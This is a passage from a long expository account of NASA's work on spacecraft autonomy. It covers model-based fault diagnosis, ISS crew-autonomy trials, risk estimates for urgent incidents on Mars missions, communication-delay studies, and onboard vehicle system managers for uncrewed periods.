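The power failure in the habitat illustrates the problem that the Advanced Caution and Warning System was meant to solve. When the experimenters cut the supply to a 28-volt converter, the equipment it powered shut off, but the display still showed the converter's switch as on. An ordinary alarm system would report the equipment that had lost power and leave people to work out what the failed items had in common.

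The new system used model-based diagnosis, as Livingstone had on Deep Space 1. According to Frank, it worked in stages:

1. Software turned sensor readings into tests, each of which passed, failed or gave no result.
2. A failed test put every fault that could have caused it under suspicion.
3. A passed test cleared every fault that would have made it fail.
4. A diagnostic program called TEAMS looked for a single remaining fault that explained all the failures. If it could not find one, it listed the smallest set of faults that might be responsible.

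Suppose a converter feeds a fan, a lamp and a pump, and all three lose power. The alarms could be caused by three separate breakdowns, a dead converter, or a fault in the main power line upstream. If a heater on the main line still works, the line is working and a dead converter is the best explanation. If the pump were still running, the converter would be working too, and the crew would need to look for separate faults in the fan and the lamp.

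A second program, the Fault Impacts Reasoner, used the same model to trace connections outward from the broken part. It first marked everything that had stopped working, then looked for equipment that still worked but had lost its backup. For example, a pump with two power supplies keeps running when one fails and may set off no alarm, but one more failure would stop it. Flight controllers work this out themselves when they look for the next worst outcome after a fault. ASU News' *Autonomous spacecraft?*, a report of a talk by Frank, adds that operators could also use "what-if" queries to find the next worst failure before it happened.

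NASA tried the system on a much larger scale with Orion, the capsule it was building to carry crews to the Moon. During Orion's uncrewed first flight in December 2014, the system analysed live data on the ground. It covered about 3,500 possible failures, from faulty sensors to the loss of major components, and monitored about 2,500 measurements. It updated its results once a second on a laptop. To test it on failures, the engineers combined ordinary Orion data with fault data they had prepared.

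Flight controllers who evaluated the system judged that, with enough training and familiarity, they could use it to understand failures quickly and respond faster and more accurately. They were the people best placed to judge, but this was a prediction rather than a measured improvement. The Orion test also had no crew who could disagree with a diagnosis, and the system only informed people and left the response to them.

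### The water analyser and the laptops

In 2014 and 2015, astronauts on the Station spent seven months managing a water analyser and 23 laptops with software designed to replace some of the help they got from controllers. Frank, Iverson and colleagues chose these two systems as examples of what a crew far from Earth might have to run. Their paper, *Demonstrating Autonomous Mission Operations Onboard the International Space Station*, reports 22 sessions in which astronauts used the software.

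The laptops were non-critical, so a mistake with one would do little harm. NASA treated the analyser, which measured organic carbon in the crew's drinking water, as critical, so flight controllers kept the final decision on its schedule. Each week, the software recommended tests and maintenance for the analyser, and an astronaut could accept the recommendations, reject them or ask for something else. The astronaut's choice went to the ground as a request, which the experimenters compared with the flight controllers' own requests.

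After each three-hour water test, the astronaut also judged whether the analyser had worked properly and whether the carbon level followed its usual trend. Crews do not normally see the data needed to make these judgements. The software provided plots with the normal range marked, along with diagrams, photographs of the parts, instructional videos and the reason for each recommended task. Astronauts with a question were to consult the software before calling Houston.

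Three programs ran behind the display. A scheduler applied fixed rules, such as testing water through a hose every week and changing the waste bag after every six runs. A model-based diagnostic program looked for known faults. An anomaly detector had learned from 46 earlier tests what normal operation looked like. Every second, it treated six readings from the analyser's water circuit as one point and measured how far that point lay from groups of similar points in the earlier data. If enough points were farther from those groups than 97.5 percent of the earlier points were, it reported an anomaly, even if it could not identify a specific fault.

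The first time an astronaut used the software to assess a test of water from a sample bag, the analyser had stopped early because the bag did not hold enough water. "I looked at the bag, and sure enough the bag was empty," an astronaut recalled. The crew member called Houston with the correct diagnosis and next step, avoiding the long exchange of questions that this fault had caused before. On a Mars mission, where messages are delayed, this could save hours.

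### What the 88 percent measured

Frank and colleagues reported an 88 percent success rate for "the combined performance of the software and crew" in managing the analyser. In their detailed results, they scored the crew and each part of the software separately, and 88 percent is the score for the anomaly detector alone.

| Task | Correct | Meaning of a correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler's recommendations | 28 of 31 | Agreed with flight controllers |
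| Anomaly detector | 52 of 59 | Agreed with experts on whether the analyser had behaved normally |
| Fault detection | 59 of 59 | Reported a fault only when there was one |
| Fault diagnosis | 57 of 59 | Named the right fault, or correctly found none |
| Astronauts' judgement | 14 of 15 | Correctly called the analyser's behaviour normal or abnormal |

Most of these scores look high partly because the analyser usually worked. Experts found something abnormal in only 7 of the 59 tests. The anomaly detector caught five of these, missed two and raised five false alarms. A program that called every test normal would also have been right in 52 of the 59 tests, the same 88 percent.

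The detector was more useful than that program would have been, because it found most of the abnormal tests. The two misses were less serious than they sound, because in both the analyser had stopped partway through, leaving the detector without data, and the diagnostic program reported a problem. However, according to Frank, astronauts generally ignored the detector because its warnings did not lead to direct action. Two of the readings it used did not appear on the crew's display, so astronauts could not always see what had caused a warning. Frank's project left the detector out of its later demonstrations for crews.

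The diagnostic program's 57 correct results include 55 tests in which there was no fault. It correctly diagnosed two of the four faults. In one of the other two cases, the analyser overheated because the cabin was too warm, but the program had no cabin temperature readings and identified the analyser's chiller as the cause. In the other, a container of chemicals had gone bad, a failure the model did not include. The program diagnosed an empty sample bag, although the water in that test had come through a hose.

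In the second case, the astronaut recognised that something was wrong but recommended the same response as the software, a check for water leaks. The score of 14 out of 15 does not count this as an error, because it measures only whether the crew could tell if the analyser was behaving normally. The analyser behaved abnormally in only four of the 15 cases, and the crew missed one of them.

Frank later wrote that crews had trusted the software's recommendations heavily and tended to follow them, so that errors in the software would mislead them. The astronauts could refuse its advice at any time, but they would have had to know the analyser well enough to recognise a bad diagnosis. Experts in Houston could catch the mistake for a crew on the Station, but a crew far from Earth would need some other way to find it, such as a display that made the program's reasoning easy to check.

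The results also provide little evidence of how well the software monitored the laptops. It issued dozens of alerts for problems such as a nearly full disk or a high temperature, but the crew seldom used the laptop monitoring, and nobody had an independent record of which alerts were correct.

Frank and colleagues concluded that the experiment "conclusively demonstrated" that an autonomous crew could use such software to manage plans and respond to faults. They acknowledged that the task was modest, taking the crew at most ten minutes a week and involving 183 data items, compared with an estimated 170,000 for the whole Station. The experiment showed that astronauts could do some of the controllers' work in orbit, on real equipment and alongside their other duties, but there were too few faults to show how reliably they would do it.

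### Starting a rack with one action

The next test concerned the execution of commands. Its scenario was a medical emergency far from Earth in which a crew had to switch on a medical facility without waiting for the ground. The designers used an equipment rack in the Station's American laboratory in place of the medical facility. Starting the rack normally required three flight controllers and could take 40 minutes.

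The procedure was long because the rack needed cooling water, electrical power, a working smoke detector and the correct computer settings, and different controllers managed each part. Stetson, Haddock and colleagues count 57 commands and 276 checks of the rack's data in *AMO EXPRESS*. Frank later reported 59 commands and 236 data items. The engineers chose this rack because it did not need to stay on all the time, so they could start it and shut it down without interrupting experiments.

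They wrote the procedure as automatic sequences in Timeliner, a scripting language already running on the Station's computers. Each sequence checked the equipment before sending a command and checked the result afterwards. Before turning on the smoke detector, for example, it checked that the sensor's readings would not immediately set off a fire alarm. If only a person could correct a problem, the sequence displayed an instruction and waited up to ten minutes, then either continued or stopped with an error message.

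An operator could start all the sequences with one action or run them one at a time. The display also let the operator pause or halt the work and check progress. Stetson and colleagues described this as adjustable autonomy, because the design would eventually let the crew take as much control as they wanted. The software could not remove the safety locks on the power switches, and the engineers did not request that ability because they doubted that safety reviewers would allow it.

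A ground controller started the first demonstration in November 2014. The rack's memory unit had already failed, and its laptop did not switch on when commanded, so the rack could not load its usual configuration files. The software was able to send the settings directly instead because the engineers had prepared for that combination of failures.

During the step-by-step run, the software also stopped at a water-flow check because the check's permitted range was too narrow. The controller judged the flow acceptable and told the sequence to continue. An astronaut working alone would have needed the controller's knowledge to tell a faulty limit from a faulty cooling system, as well as the ability to resume the sequence. Later that day, the single-action start-up ran to completion.

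The engineers had reduced the information an operator needed to 23 status items, but long gaps between display updates left the user wondering what was happening. Stetson and colleagues asked whether brief messages would be enough for a crew, or whether the crew should be able to call up more detailed readings and procedures when something went wrong. After repeated demonstrations with the rack, Frank thought showing some information only on request was one way to simplify such displays.

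In a second demonstration, astronauts started and monitored the rack themselves. They could choose when to press the button, but only within the time that flight controllers had scheduled. The two demonstrations showed that one person could begin work that normally occupied three controllers, but people on the ground still chose the rack, approved the software and planned the activity. The first demonstration had taken 22 months to develop, test and get through NASA's boards and safety panels.

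### Crews planning their own work

A crew can also gain independence from Earth by doing its own planning, which does not require software to control any equipment. *Utilization of the International Space Station for Crew Autonomous Scheduling Test (CAST)* (2017) describes NASA's interest in letting crew members help develop their own schedules, individually or together.

In these self-scheduling studies, astronauts used Playbook, a web-based planning tool, to plan an entire day and then carried out the activities. This gave them more authority over their time than the other Station tests did. The astronauts with the water analyser could only request activities for one device, and those with the rack worked at a time that ground teams chose.

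Such a plan still has to respect limits that may not be obvious to the person making it. Some activities must happen at a fixed time, and others need equipment or people that someone else is using. Ground planners know many of these limits from experience. If a crew takes over their work, the software has to show these limits and explain why a proposed change will not work.

*AMO-EXPRESS-2.5* (Allen, Elkins and colleagues, 2021) presents a design for a third rack demonstration that would combine scheduling with automatic start-up. In earlier tests, crews could not schedule an activity and carry it out on the same day. Under the new plan, mission control would choose the day, and the astronaut would choose the time.

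The scheduler would read the Station's official plan and colour each part of the astronaut's day. Green meant free, yellow meant a possible conflict with a task that could move, and grey meant unavailable, with the reason given. The astronaut could place the 40-minute activity in a green or yellow slot, and move it later or cancel it before it began. The scheduler could not alter the official plan, so the astronaut had to check the plan's separate display to see whether the chosen time was still suitable.

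This version used a simulated rack, which reduced the risk to the Station and let the designers choose in advance which failures the crew would face. The water analyser test had depended on faults that happened to occur, and there had been only four in seven months. In some of the simulated scenarios the cooling system would fail and recover, and in others it would not. The crew would have to understand what had happened, respond and change their plans if necessary, while mission control stood by to keep the demonstration running.

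## 2018 to 2022: what the record of past failures showed

NASA's crew trials in the 2010s mostly treated autonomy as a matter of workload and time. In August 2018, NASA's Human Research Program held a two-day meeting at Ames Research Center about a more dangerous problem, a serious, unforeseen fault on a ship whose four astronauts could not wait for Mission Control. Alonso Vera, who led the centre's work on human-systems integration, brought a count of serious faults on the Station. Over the next four years, he and his colleagues added a count for Apollo and replayed old failures with a communication delay. NASA drew on this work when it rated the loss of ground support as a high risk to crews on the Moon and Mars.

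### The meeting at Ames

*Supporting Crew Autonomy in Deep Space Exploration* (Wu and Vera, 2019) describes a meeting of 59 people from NASA, the armed forces, universities and companies. The organisers wanted to discuss critical-system faults that had uncertain consequences and that a crew would have to start investigating at once. They set aside emergencies with well-established responses and problems slow enough for Earth to handle.

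Vera had searched the Station's "items for investigation", its records of equipment problems, for high-priority cases, which involved parts that had no backup or whose failure left the system without one. He found about 67 since 2000, more than 65 percent of them from the years up to 2006. They affected every major system. He singled out two, a stuck valve in the cooling system and a poorly performing carbon dioxide remover, which took between two weeks and two months to resolve. In both cases, controllers had first worked quickly to find out how fast the problem was growing and what might fail next. Vera argued that with a round-trip communication delay of 40 minutes, the crew would have to begin that work themselves.

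Station crews had little practice making decisions without Mission Control. Wu and Vera cite a 2018 study by Tokadlı and Dorneich, who divided the Station's decision-making into 14 functions. Mission Control performed 11 of them alone and shared the other three with the crew.

NASA engineers at the meeting presented the fault-tracing software from the Deep Space Habitat and the water-analyser software from the Station. Both could help only with problems their developers had anticipated. Wu and Vera concluded that existing technology could handle problems similar to earlier ones, and that people supplied whatever else was needed.

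### What the totals count

Published totals for the two programmes differ because they cover different categories.

| Category | What it includes | Apollo (11 crewed flights) | Station (to 2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All anomalies | Everything in the mission reports, from harmless to life-threatening | 362 | Not given |
| High-priority items | Problems with parts that had no backup, or whose failure left none | Not given | 67 or 68 |
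| Urgent incidents | Anomalies that an engineering expert judged significant enough to need urgent diagnosis | 35 | 33 |

The criteria for the last row come from *Toward Enabling Safe Earth-Independent Mission Operations*, by Wu, Parisi and colleagues. An anomaly qualified if it affected a critical system such as power or life support, used up an essential resource such as air, or involved serious uncertainty. Uncertainty meant that no procedure existed, harm might follow quickly, and engineers had to find the cause with a fault tree, a diagram of the failure's possible causes.

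An incident had to meet only one of the three conditions to be included. However, the slides for *Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions* (Parisi, Panontin and colleagues, 2023) describe the same 33 Station incidents as unanticipated, urgent and of unknown origin. A power failure with an obvious cause and a prepared response would meet the first definition but not the second, so the 33 may include some incidents that a crew could have handled from a manual.

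The slides also give 68 high-priority items, while other accounts give 67. Wu and colleagues call all 67 urgent in their introduction but later count 33 as urgent. Using 67 instead of 33 raises the average from 1.7 to 3.5 incidents a year over the 19 years from 2001 to 2019.

The rate was well above this average early in the Station's life and fell later. According to Valinia and colleagues, urgent incidents occurred three to four times a year during the first six years, which would account for 18 to 24 of the 33. That leaves 9 to 15 over the other 13 years, or roughly one a year.

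Buckland and colleagues found that Apollo crews relied heavily on Mission Control's expertise during significant anomalies on 10 of the 11 flights. There were 35 urgent incidents, an average of about three per flight, and no flight lasted as long as two weeks.

### From a count to a probability

Suppose that urgent incidents occur independently of one another and at a constant average rate. The chance of at least one during a mission is then

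P = 1 − exp(−rate × time)

The expected number of incidents is rate × time, and the chance of none is exp(−rate × time). At 1.7 incidents a year, the expected number in 30 days is 0.14. The chance of none is exp(−0.14), or 87 percent, which leaves a 13 percent chance of one or more. Over three years, the expected number is 5.1 and the chance of none falls to 0.6 percent.

The table repeats the calculation for other rates. Nine months is about the length of a slow trip to Mars.

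| Urgent incidents a year | Basis for the rate | 30 days | Nine months | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | Station average | 13% | 72% | Over 99% |
| 3.5 | Station's first six years | 25% | 93% | Over 99% |
| 1 | Station's later years | 8% | 53% | 95% |
| 0.17 | A tenth of the Station average | 1% | 12% | 40% |

A ship on its first voyage to Mars would be a new vehicle, so the Station's early years may be a better guide than its later ones. Some of the Station's early faults probably occurred because astronauts were still assembling it in orbit and adding new equipment. A Mars ship could spend its first months near Earth or the Moon, where its builders could find and correct early faults before the crew left for Mars.

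Size alone is a poor basis for predicting failures. A ship smaller and simpler than the Station might have fewer urgent incidents because it would have fewer parts to fail. The Station has about 350,000 sensors, and its American segment alone runs more than 1.5 million lines of code. But the Apollo spacecraft were much smaller than the Station and had urgent incidents far more often. Slides by Buckland and colleagues give a rounded average of three Apollo anomalies per mission day. About one in ten was urgent, or one roughly every three or four days. Apollo flights were short and full of risky manoeuvres, and each vehicle was new, so this rate would not persist for three years.

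The formula also works when the rate varies. If incidents are independent but more frequent at the beginning, the expected total replaces rate × time. Dependence between incidents changes the result more. If one failure tends to cause others, the same average produces more missions with no incidents and more with several at once. Uncertainty about the rate also lowers the estimate slightly. If the true rate is equally likely to be half or one and a half times the Station's average, the chance of at least one incident over nine months is 66 percent instead of 72.

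For missions of two or three years, the conclusion holds under most of these changes. Only a very large improvement over the Station would make a crew likely to avoid urgent incidents. Estimates for short missions are much less certain. Wu and Vera wrote that the chance of a high-priority item in any 30-day period during the Station's first years was greater than 60 percent. Assuming a constant rate, their counts give only 40 to 45 percent, and those counts include items that were not urgent.

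All 33 urgent incidents on the Station ended without the loss of the crew or the vehicle, with Mission Control's help. To estimate the danger to an independent crew, we would need to know how often it would fail to resolve such an incident, and nobody has measured that. Two made-up rates show how much it matters. If a crew resolved 95 percent of urgent incidents, the chance of at least one unresolved incident in three years would be 1 − exp(−5.1 × 0.05), or about 23 percent. If it resolved 99 percent, the chance would be about 5 percent. Valinia and colleagues drew a curve for unresolved anomalies, but they described its shape as hypothetical.

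### How the risk became red

NASA's Human System Risk Board tracks about 30 risks to people in space. Most concern the effects of spaceflight on the body and mind, but the human-systems integration architecture (HSIA) risk is essentially that the crew will be unable to keep the vehicle working. The architecture covers everything that lets people and machines carry out a mission together, including the crew, the vehicle, the experts on Earth, their data and their displays. The formal risk is that a crew cannot respond adequately to an unanticipated critical malfunction or carry out a safety-critical procedure. By 2024, NASA had renamed this risk "Earth Independent Human-Systems Operations", according to Parisi and colleagues.

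Much of the evidence came from a needs analysis that Panontin, Parisi and colleagues (2021) summarised in *Human-Systems Integration Needs Analysis for On-board Anomaly Resolution During Earth Independent Operations*. They argued that weak communications, few spare parts and slow evacuation would all reduce the help a crew could get from Earth. Buckland and colleagues take the rate of 1.7 urgent incidents a year from Panontin's work. They report that NASA's researchers built the wider case by watching Station engineers investigate anomalies as they happened, interviewing astronauts, controllers and instructors, reading flight logs, and studying how people in similar fields find faults.

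The board scores each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for consequence. It gave the HSIA risk the highest likelihood everywhere, even on the Station. Only the consequence changes with the mission:

| Mission | Likelihood | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Low Earth orbit | 5 | 2 |
| Lunar orbit | 5 | 2 |
| Lunar surface | 5 | 3 |
| Mars, preparatory, under a year | 5 | 4 |
| Mars, landing, two years or more | 5 | 5 |

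NASA accepts the risk in low Earth orbit because Mission Control can usually limit the damage. It rates the risk red, or high, for missions to the lunar surface and Mars. The count showed that serious faults would happen, and the rating rose with distance because a crew would have less help and fewer ways to escape. NASA's researchers estimated the increase in risk from past cases and expert judgement, since no crew had faced such a fault so far from Earth.

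The 2022 study by NASA's Engineering and Safety Center examined the HSIA risk alongside the dangers of radiation and weightlessness, and considered whether a faster trip could reduce all three. A round trip of 400 days or less would at least halve the expected number of failures, but at 1.7 incidents a year, the chance of at least one would still be about 84 percent. The communication delay would remain, and new engines or a rotating ship with artificial gravity could make the vehicle more complex and introduce new faults.

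Valinia and colleagues also considered making the ship more reliable. Better testing and sturdier equipment reduce the number of failures, but engineers can only test for failures they can imagine. The Station went through NASA's engineering process and still had unexpected failures. The researchers therefore called for a different way of combining crew, software and ground support, whatever the length of the trip.

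In slides titled *Integrated Human Health Risk Assessment*, Valinia, Allen and colleagues (2022) acknowledged that they had no strong quantitative estimates of the combined risks. They had an estimate of at least a 1 in 90 chance that a crew member would die from illness or injury on a 730-day Mars mission, but no equivalent figure for the HSIA risk.

### Replaying old failures with a delay

To find out what a crew would have to do alone, NASA's researchers reconstructed past failures from transcripts, mission reports and Station records, then imagined each one with a longer communication delay. Their most detailed example, described by Parisi and colleagues, is the 2013 failure of one of the Station's two external cooling loops. The loop's pump shut itself down because the coolant was too cold. The second loop could not cool everything, so critical equipment might have overheated.

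One controller immediately began restarting the pump while others decided what to turn off and what to move to the second loop. The crew continued its normal work. After half an hour, the loop was still too cold, although controllers had commanded a valve to bypass the cooling. They moved the valve through its full range and found that its position was wrong. Meanwhile, engineers searched test and manufacturing records that existed only on Earth. They drew fault trees, analysed how the ammonia in the loop would behave, and tried moving the valve beyond its normal limits. Four shifts worked around the clock for 12 days before managers decided on a spacewalk to replace the pump module.

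Parisi and colleagues then replayed the first two hours with a one-way delay of 20 minutes. The four astronauts would have to make sense of about 30 alarms. Two would restart the pump, one following the procedure and the other checking it, as in Mission Control. The other two would decide which equipment to shut down. When the loop stayed cold, the crew would have to test the valve, because controllers would not risk commanding it without knowing its current state. Someone would also have to keep Earth informed. If engineers needed 15 minutes to consider a question, their answer would arrive 55 minutes after the crew asked it.

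Parisi and colleagues expected this to overwhelm a small crew, but no crew tried it. Their replay also kept most of the original division of labour and gave the controllers' tasks to the astronauts. A ship designed for Mars could restart the pump and shut down equipment automatically, which would free two or more people to investigate. The later work would be harder for the crew to take over, because they would need the engineers' records, their knowledge of ammonia and a spare pump.

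Apollo 13 suggests that even the delay expected on new lunar missions could cause trouble. After an oxygen tank exploded in 1970, the crew had to start up the lunar module and save navigation data before the command module's power ran out. Controllers thought the crew had 18 minutes for a transfer that normally took about 20. They shortened the procedure as they went, while one person in Houston answered questions from three astronauts doing different jobs. With a 14-second round-trip delay, ten questions asked one after another would add 2 minutes and 20 seconds of waiting.

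Parisi and colleagues used such cases to estimate which work the crew would have to take over as the communication delay grew. With a round-trip delay of 5 to 10 seconds, controllers begin to lose the ability to correct an astronaut's actions in time. At one to five minutes, the crew must make some urgent decisions alone. At around ten minutes, the crew must take over immediate management of the vehicle, though Earth can still help with planning and analysis. These thresholds are rough because no crewed mission has operated with a delay much longer than Apollo's three seconds.

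### What experiments with delay found

Experiments support the general direction of these estimates. Several studies in mock spacecraft and other simulated missions found that communication between crew and ground got worse as the delay increased. After reviewing NASA's tests in 2013, Rader and colleagues warned that in a fast-changing situation, the two groups' understanding and actions "can and will diverge rapidly". The crew may have moved on to a second problem while controllers are still answering a question about the first.

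The evidence is thinnest for lunar delays. Of the 32 results that Parisi and colleagues reviewed in 2024, 28 involved one-way delays of 30 seconds to 22 minutes, in the range for Mars, and three involved delays under two seconds. In the single lunar-range experiment, air traffic controllers found a five-second delay less acceptable than a one-second delay. Its participants and tasks were too different from those of a space mission to predict how well a lunar crew would perform.

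Among 92 simulated missions, the reviewers found only one, Mars-500, with any communication delay in the lunar range. Its delay varied between 8 and 736 seconds, but its organisers have not published separate results for the shorter delays.

Kintz and colleagues, who studied communication delays on the Station, cautioned in 2016 that simple simulations may underestimate the harm from delays, especially for complex or dangerous tasks when something has gone wrong. When a task is easy, people can catch up after waiting for an answer. This may be why the crews in the Deep Space Habitat in 2012 reported more effort at a longer delay but still finished most of their work. An unfamiliar failure leaves less time, and people cannot take the next step if it depends on a diagnosis they do not have. Experimenters also usually understand the faults they simulate, so the answer is known before the crew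 starts looking for it.

Simple tests could also exaggerate some effects. Participants without astronaut training may depend more on the ground, and crews cope better with a delay when they use better messages and procedures. Parisi and colleagues listed other weaknesses in past studies, including small samples, few controls and inconsistent definitions of an emergency. The available experiments give good reason to expect that a long delay will worsen coordination, but they cannot show how much it raises the risk of losing a crew.

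### Should software help people or replace them?

Vera's group concluded that AI should help a crew monitor data, notice trends and test explanations, while people continue to solve unfamiliar problems. Buckland and colleagues stated that AI "will not replace human creativity, critical thinking, and problem-solving". In their slides, they listed four mistaken assumptions: that engineers can prevent anomalies, that Mission Control can handle them despite the delay, that more training can prepare a crew for them, and that AI will deal with them. They thought crews would need progress in all four areas because none would be enough alone.

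Their main reason was that software of the time either relied on knowledge its developers had supplied or learned from many examples, but urgent anomalies on the Station were rare and usually different from one another. At the 2018 meeting, Steve Hillenius of Ames reported a test of whether machine learning could help with unexpected problems. He and his colleagues scored three cases from an undersea training mission, including a laptop that would not charge and a dive disrupted by bad weather. On a scale from 1 (very difficult for machine learning) through 3 (possible) to 5 (very easy), the cases scored between 1.8 and 3.5. Wu and Vera took this to mean that none was suitable for machine learning, although the upper scores suggest that some of the work was possible. Three minor problems scored with a checklist are also weak evidence about the limits of software.

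The case for giving software more of the work is strong, and much of it rests on the same group's evidence. In these histories, large teams on Earth solved the hard problems. On a Mars ship without such software, four generalists would have to solve them. Valinia and colleagues expected radiation and weightlessness to reduce the crew's abilities during the trip, and they expected pre-flight training to fade. The crew might be in its worst condition on arrival at Mars, when help from Earth is also weakest. Software does not have these problems, and it can respond while the crew is asleep, ill or outside the ship.

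Wu and colleagues also note that most spaceflight anomalies already have a prepared response. Automating more of those responses would leave astronauts time for the rest. Even for some surprises, somebody already has relevant knowledge. When lightning struck Apollo 12 just after launch in 1969, Mission Control began receiving data that looked random. One controller happened to recognize the pattern from an earlier test and knew which equipment was affected. The crew switched that equipment to its secondary power source, and the readings returned. A program that could search every past test for a similar pattern would not have depended on the right person being on duty.

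Apollo 14 better supports the case for keeping people in control. About four hours before the planned descent to the Moon in 1971, controllers noticed that the lunar module's computer had registered a command to abort the landing, although nobody had given one. The signal cleared when the crew tapped the panel, which suggested a loose piece of metal in the switch. If the false command had been present during the descent, the computer would have aborted the landing. Programmers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote a procedure to make the computer ignore the switch. Several simulated landings crashed before they had a version that worked, which the crew then entered by hand. Diagnostic software might have identified the bad switch, but the crew also needed a new way to override the computer, and people on Earth had to invent and test it within hours.

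Language models have since weakened the claim that software can work only on problems its developers foresaw, because they can suggest causes and procedures that nobody wrote into them. A crew would still have to check each suggestion against the vehicle, with fewer people and simulators than the Apollo 14 team had. More automation also adds parts that can fail. Buckland and colleagues warned that autonomous systems can reduce the number and severity of anomalies or increase both, depending on how well engineers build them.

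This evidence supports automating the first, urgent steps of a response where engineers understand the system and the action is safe. The evidence is less clear on whether the crew or the software should lead the diagnosis afterwards, because nobody had compared a small crew using good software aids with software working alone on a realistic, unfamiliar failure. A crew would also not always be aboard to make the decision. Terry Fong, NASA's senior scientist for autonomous systems, told the 2018 meeting that Gateway, a station then planned for lunar orbit, would have people aboard for only about 30 days a year.

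## 2018 to 2026: spacecraft that manage themselves between crews

Gateway would have been empty for about eleven months of each year, so software would have had to run it whenever controllers on Earth could not. For this purpose, NASA's engineers worked on a vehicle system manager, which is onboard software that plans, issues commands and handles faults across all of a spacecraft's systems. They reported a laboratory test of one in 2018 and then developed another for Gateway. In March 2026, NASA paused the station in favour of a base on the Moon's surface, which may also be empty for months at a time.

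### What changes when nobody is aboard

*Spacecraft Dormancy Autonomy Analysis for a Crewed Martian Mission* (Badger, 2018) examined a ship that waits in orbit around Mars while its crew explores the surface. Engineers call such a ship "dormant", but most of its systems keep working as before. Life support is the main exception, because nobody is aboard.

Many faults matter less in an empty ship, but some become harder to deal with. On the Station, astronauts take samples and readings by hand, and they and Mission Control do much of the work of responding to leaks and other emergencies. An empty ship near Mars has nobody to take a reading or close a valve, and a radio link with long delays and low bandwidth limits what controllers know about its condition. Badger's two strongest reasons for automation were this limited knowledge and how quickly some problems become critical.

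A valve that astronauts would turn by hand needs either a motor or a robot to turn it when the ship is empty. Badger noted that motors throughout the ship might weigh more than a robot and complicate the backup arrangements. Designers face a similar choice between installing sensors everywhere and having a robot carry some of them around. They could also accept more risk and leave certain repairs to the returning crew, who would work in spacesuits if necessary.

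In a NASA test on the Station, a free-flying robot called Bumble found a simulated ventilation blockage, an "astronaut sock", without human guidance and reported it, according to ExecutiveGov. In an empty spacecraft, another machine would still have to clear the blockage.

Software may also have to determine which data controllers see. Aerospace America describes a demonstration in which a stand-in for Gateway ranked its data for transmission according to its current activities and health. Ranking makes good use of limited bandwidth but makes mistakes harder to catch, because the readings that would expose a wrong diagnosis might be far down the queue.

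### Scheduling the electricity

The 2018 test took place at Johnson Space Center, with real computers and power equipment connected to a simulated habitat. *Development and Testing of a Vehicle Management System* (Aaseng, Frank and colleagues) describes how the manager shared electricity among 13 pieces of equipment. Six were the habitat's computers and network switches. The other seven, including fans, a water dispenser and a rack of experiments, were simulated.

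The manager worked in a repeating cycle:

1. A separate power controller forecast the power and energy available over the next two hours.
2. The scheduler divided those two hours into 24 slots of five minutes and decided which loads would be on in each slot. With 13 loads, this made a plan of 312 steps.
3. The executive, the program that carried out the plan, sent it to the power controller with a priority for each load. The power controller then switched the loads on and off.
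4. Diagnostic programs, including those of the Advanced Caution and Warning System, looked for faults and worked out which equipment each fault affected.
5. After five minutes, or immediately after a fault, the cycle began again with a new forecast.

The scheduler treated its task as an optimisation problem. Let *x* be 1 if load *i* is on in slot *t* and 0 if it is off, and let *p* be the load's power in kilowatts. The main limits are then

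sum of *p*(*i*) × *x*(*i*, *t*) over all loads on a distribution unit ≤ that unit's power limit, in every slot

sum of *p*(*i*) × *x*(*i*, *t*) × 5/60 over all loads and slots ≤ energy available, in kilowatt-hours

Other rules came from the equipment. One life-support machine turned carbon dioxide and hydrogen into methane, and a second recovered hydrogen from the methane. The habitat could not store methane, so the two machines had to run at the same time, and they had to stop for 15 minutes after every 100 minutes of operation. The experiment rack contained a freezer, so the rack could not stay off for more than 30 minutes.

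The manager monitored 208 measurements and could detect 159 faults, of which 152 were in the power system, five in life support and two in the computers.

Aaseng and colleagues ran eight scenarios. Two had no faults, one in sunlight and one in darkness. Three disrupted the flight computers by disabling one, cutting power to two, or corrupting their messages. In the remaining three, the habitat lost a battery, regained it, or had a fault in one of the paired life-support machines. After the life-support fault, the manager turned off the other machine and kept both off in the new schedule.

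### Losing a battery in the dark

The battery failure was the most complex case. The habitat had entered a 55-minute eclipse, when its solar arrays would produce no power. It had two batteries, and the engineers allowed the manager to use 30 percent of each, or 1.134 kilowatt-hours. Together, these allowances were just enough to run everything until sunrise. Five minutes into the eclipse, a switch failed and cut off one battery.

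The three lowest-priority loads went off first: a fan for the oxygen generator, a cabin-air fan and an atmosphere monitor. This was not enough, and the next load on the list was the experiment rack with its freezer. The table shows the choices in the worst case, in which the fault occurs at the start of the eclipse.

| Choice | Energy needed (kWh) | Result with 1.134 kWh available |
|---|---|---|
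| Keep all 13 loads on | 2.21 | Far too much |
| Turn off the three lowest-priority loads | 1.20 | Too much by 0.06 |
| Also turn off the experiment rack throughout | 1.02 | Enough, but the freezer warms up |
| Turn off the rack for 30 minutes only | 1.10 | Enough, with 0.04 to spare |

The scheduler found the last solution and turned the rack off as early as possible. A simple priority list would have sacrificed the freezer samples. The quick response, followed by a slower search for a better plan, resembles the Station's layered responses.

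The priorities were suitable only for an empty habitat. If people had been aboard, the first response would have stopped a cabin fan, interfered with the oxygen supply and turned off the instrument that checked the air. A manager for a crewed vehicle needs different priorities and has to switch to them before anyone enters.

Aaseng and colleagues reported that every program worked as intended in the test, but the test was limited. The team invented the power figures for the simulated equipment to create interesting problems, and each load could only be on or off, whereas many real devices run at several power levels. The scheduler and the executive ran on an ordinary desktop computer because the team had not yet moved them to the flight computers. The team also called for tests with a wider variety of faults.

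The engineers did not test what would happen if the scheduler repeatedly exceeded the power controller's energy forecast. The controller did not reject such schedules. It would divert energy to recharge the battery and make less available in the next forecast, so the available energy could eventually fall to zero even though both programs were following their own rules. Frank later reported that the engineers had enlarged the test to 24 loads and about 50 operating rules.

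### Repairing a plan after an engine fault

Many activities on a spacecraft depend on one another, so a fault can upset plans many hours ahead. In *Integrating Planning, Diagnosis, and Execution for Vehicle Systems Management*, Aaseng, Do and colleagues (2023) gave a prototype manager for Gateway a plan built around an engine burn to change the station's orbit. The burn would take 4 minutes with the main engine or an hour with the weaker backup engines.

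Two independent chains of electronics could control the main engine. If one failed, the engine still worked, so the manager recorded the loss of a backup and left the plan alone. If both failed, the manager had to use the weaker engines. It first tried up to three times to clear each fault, because some faults were temporary.

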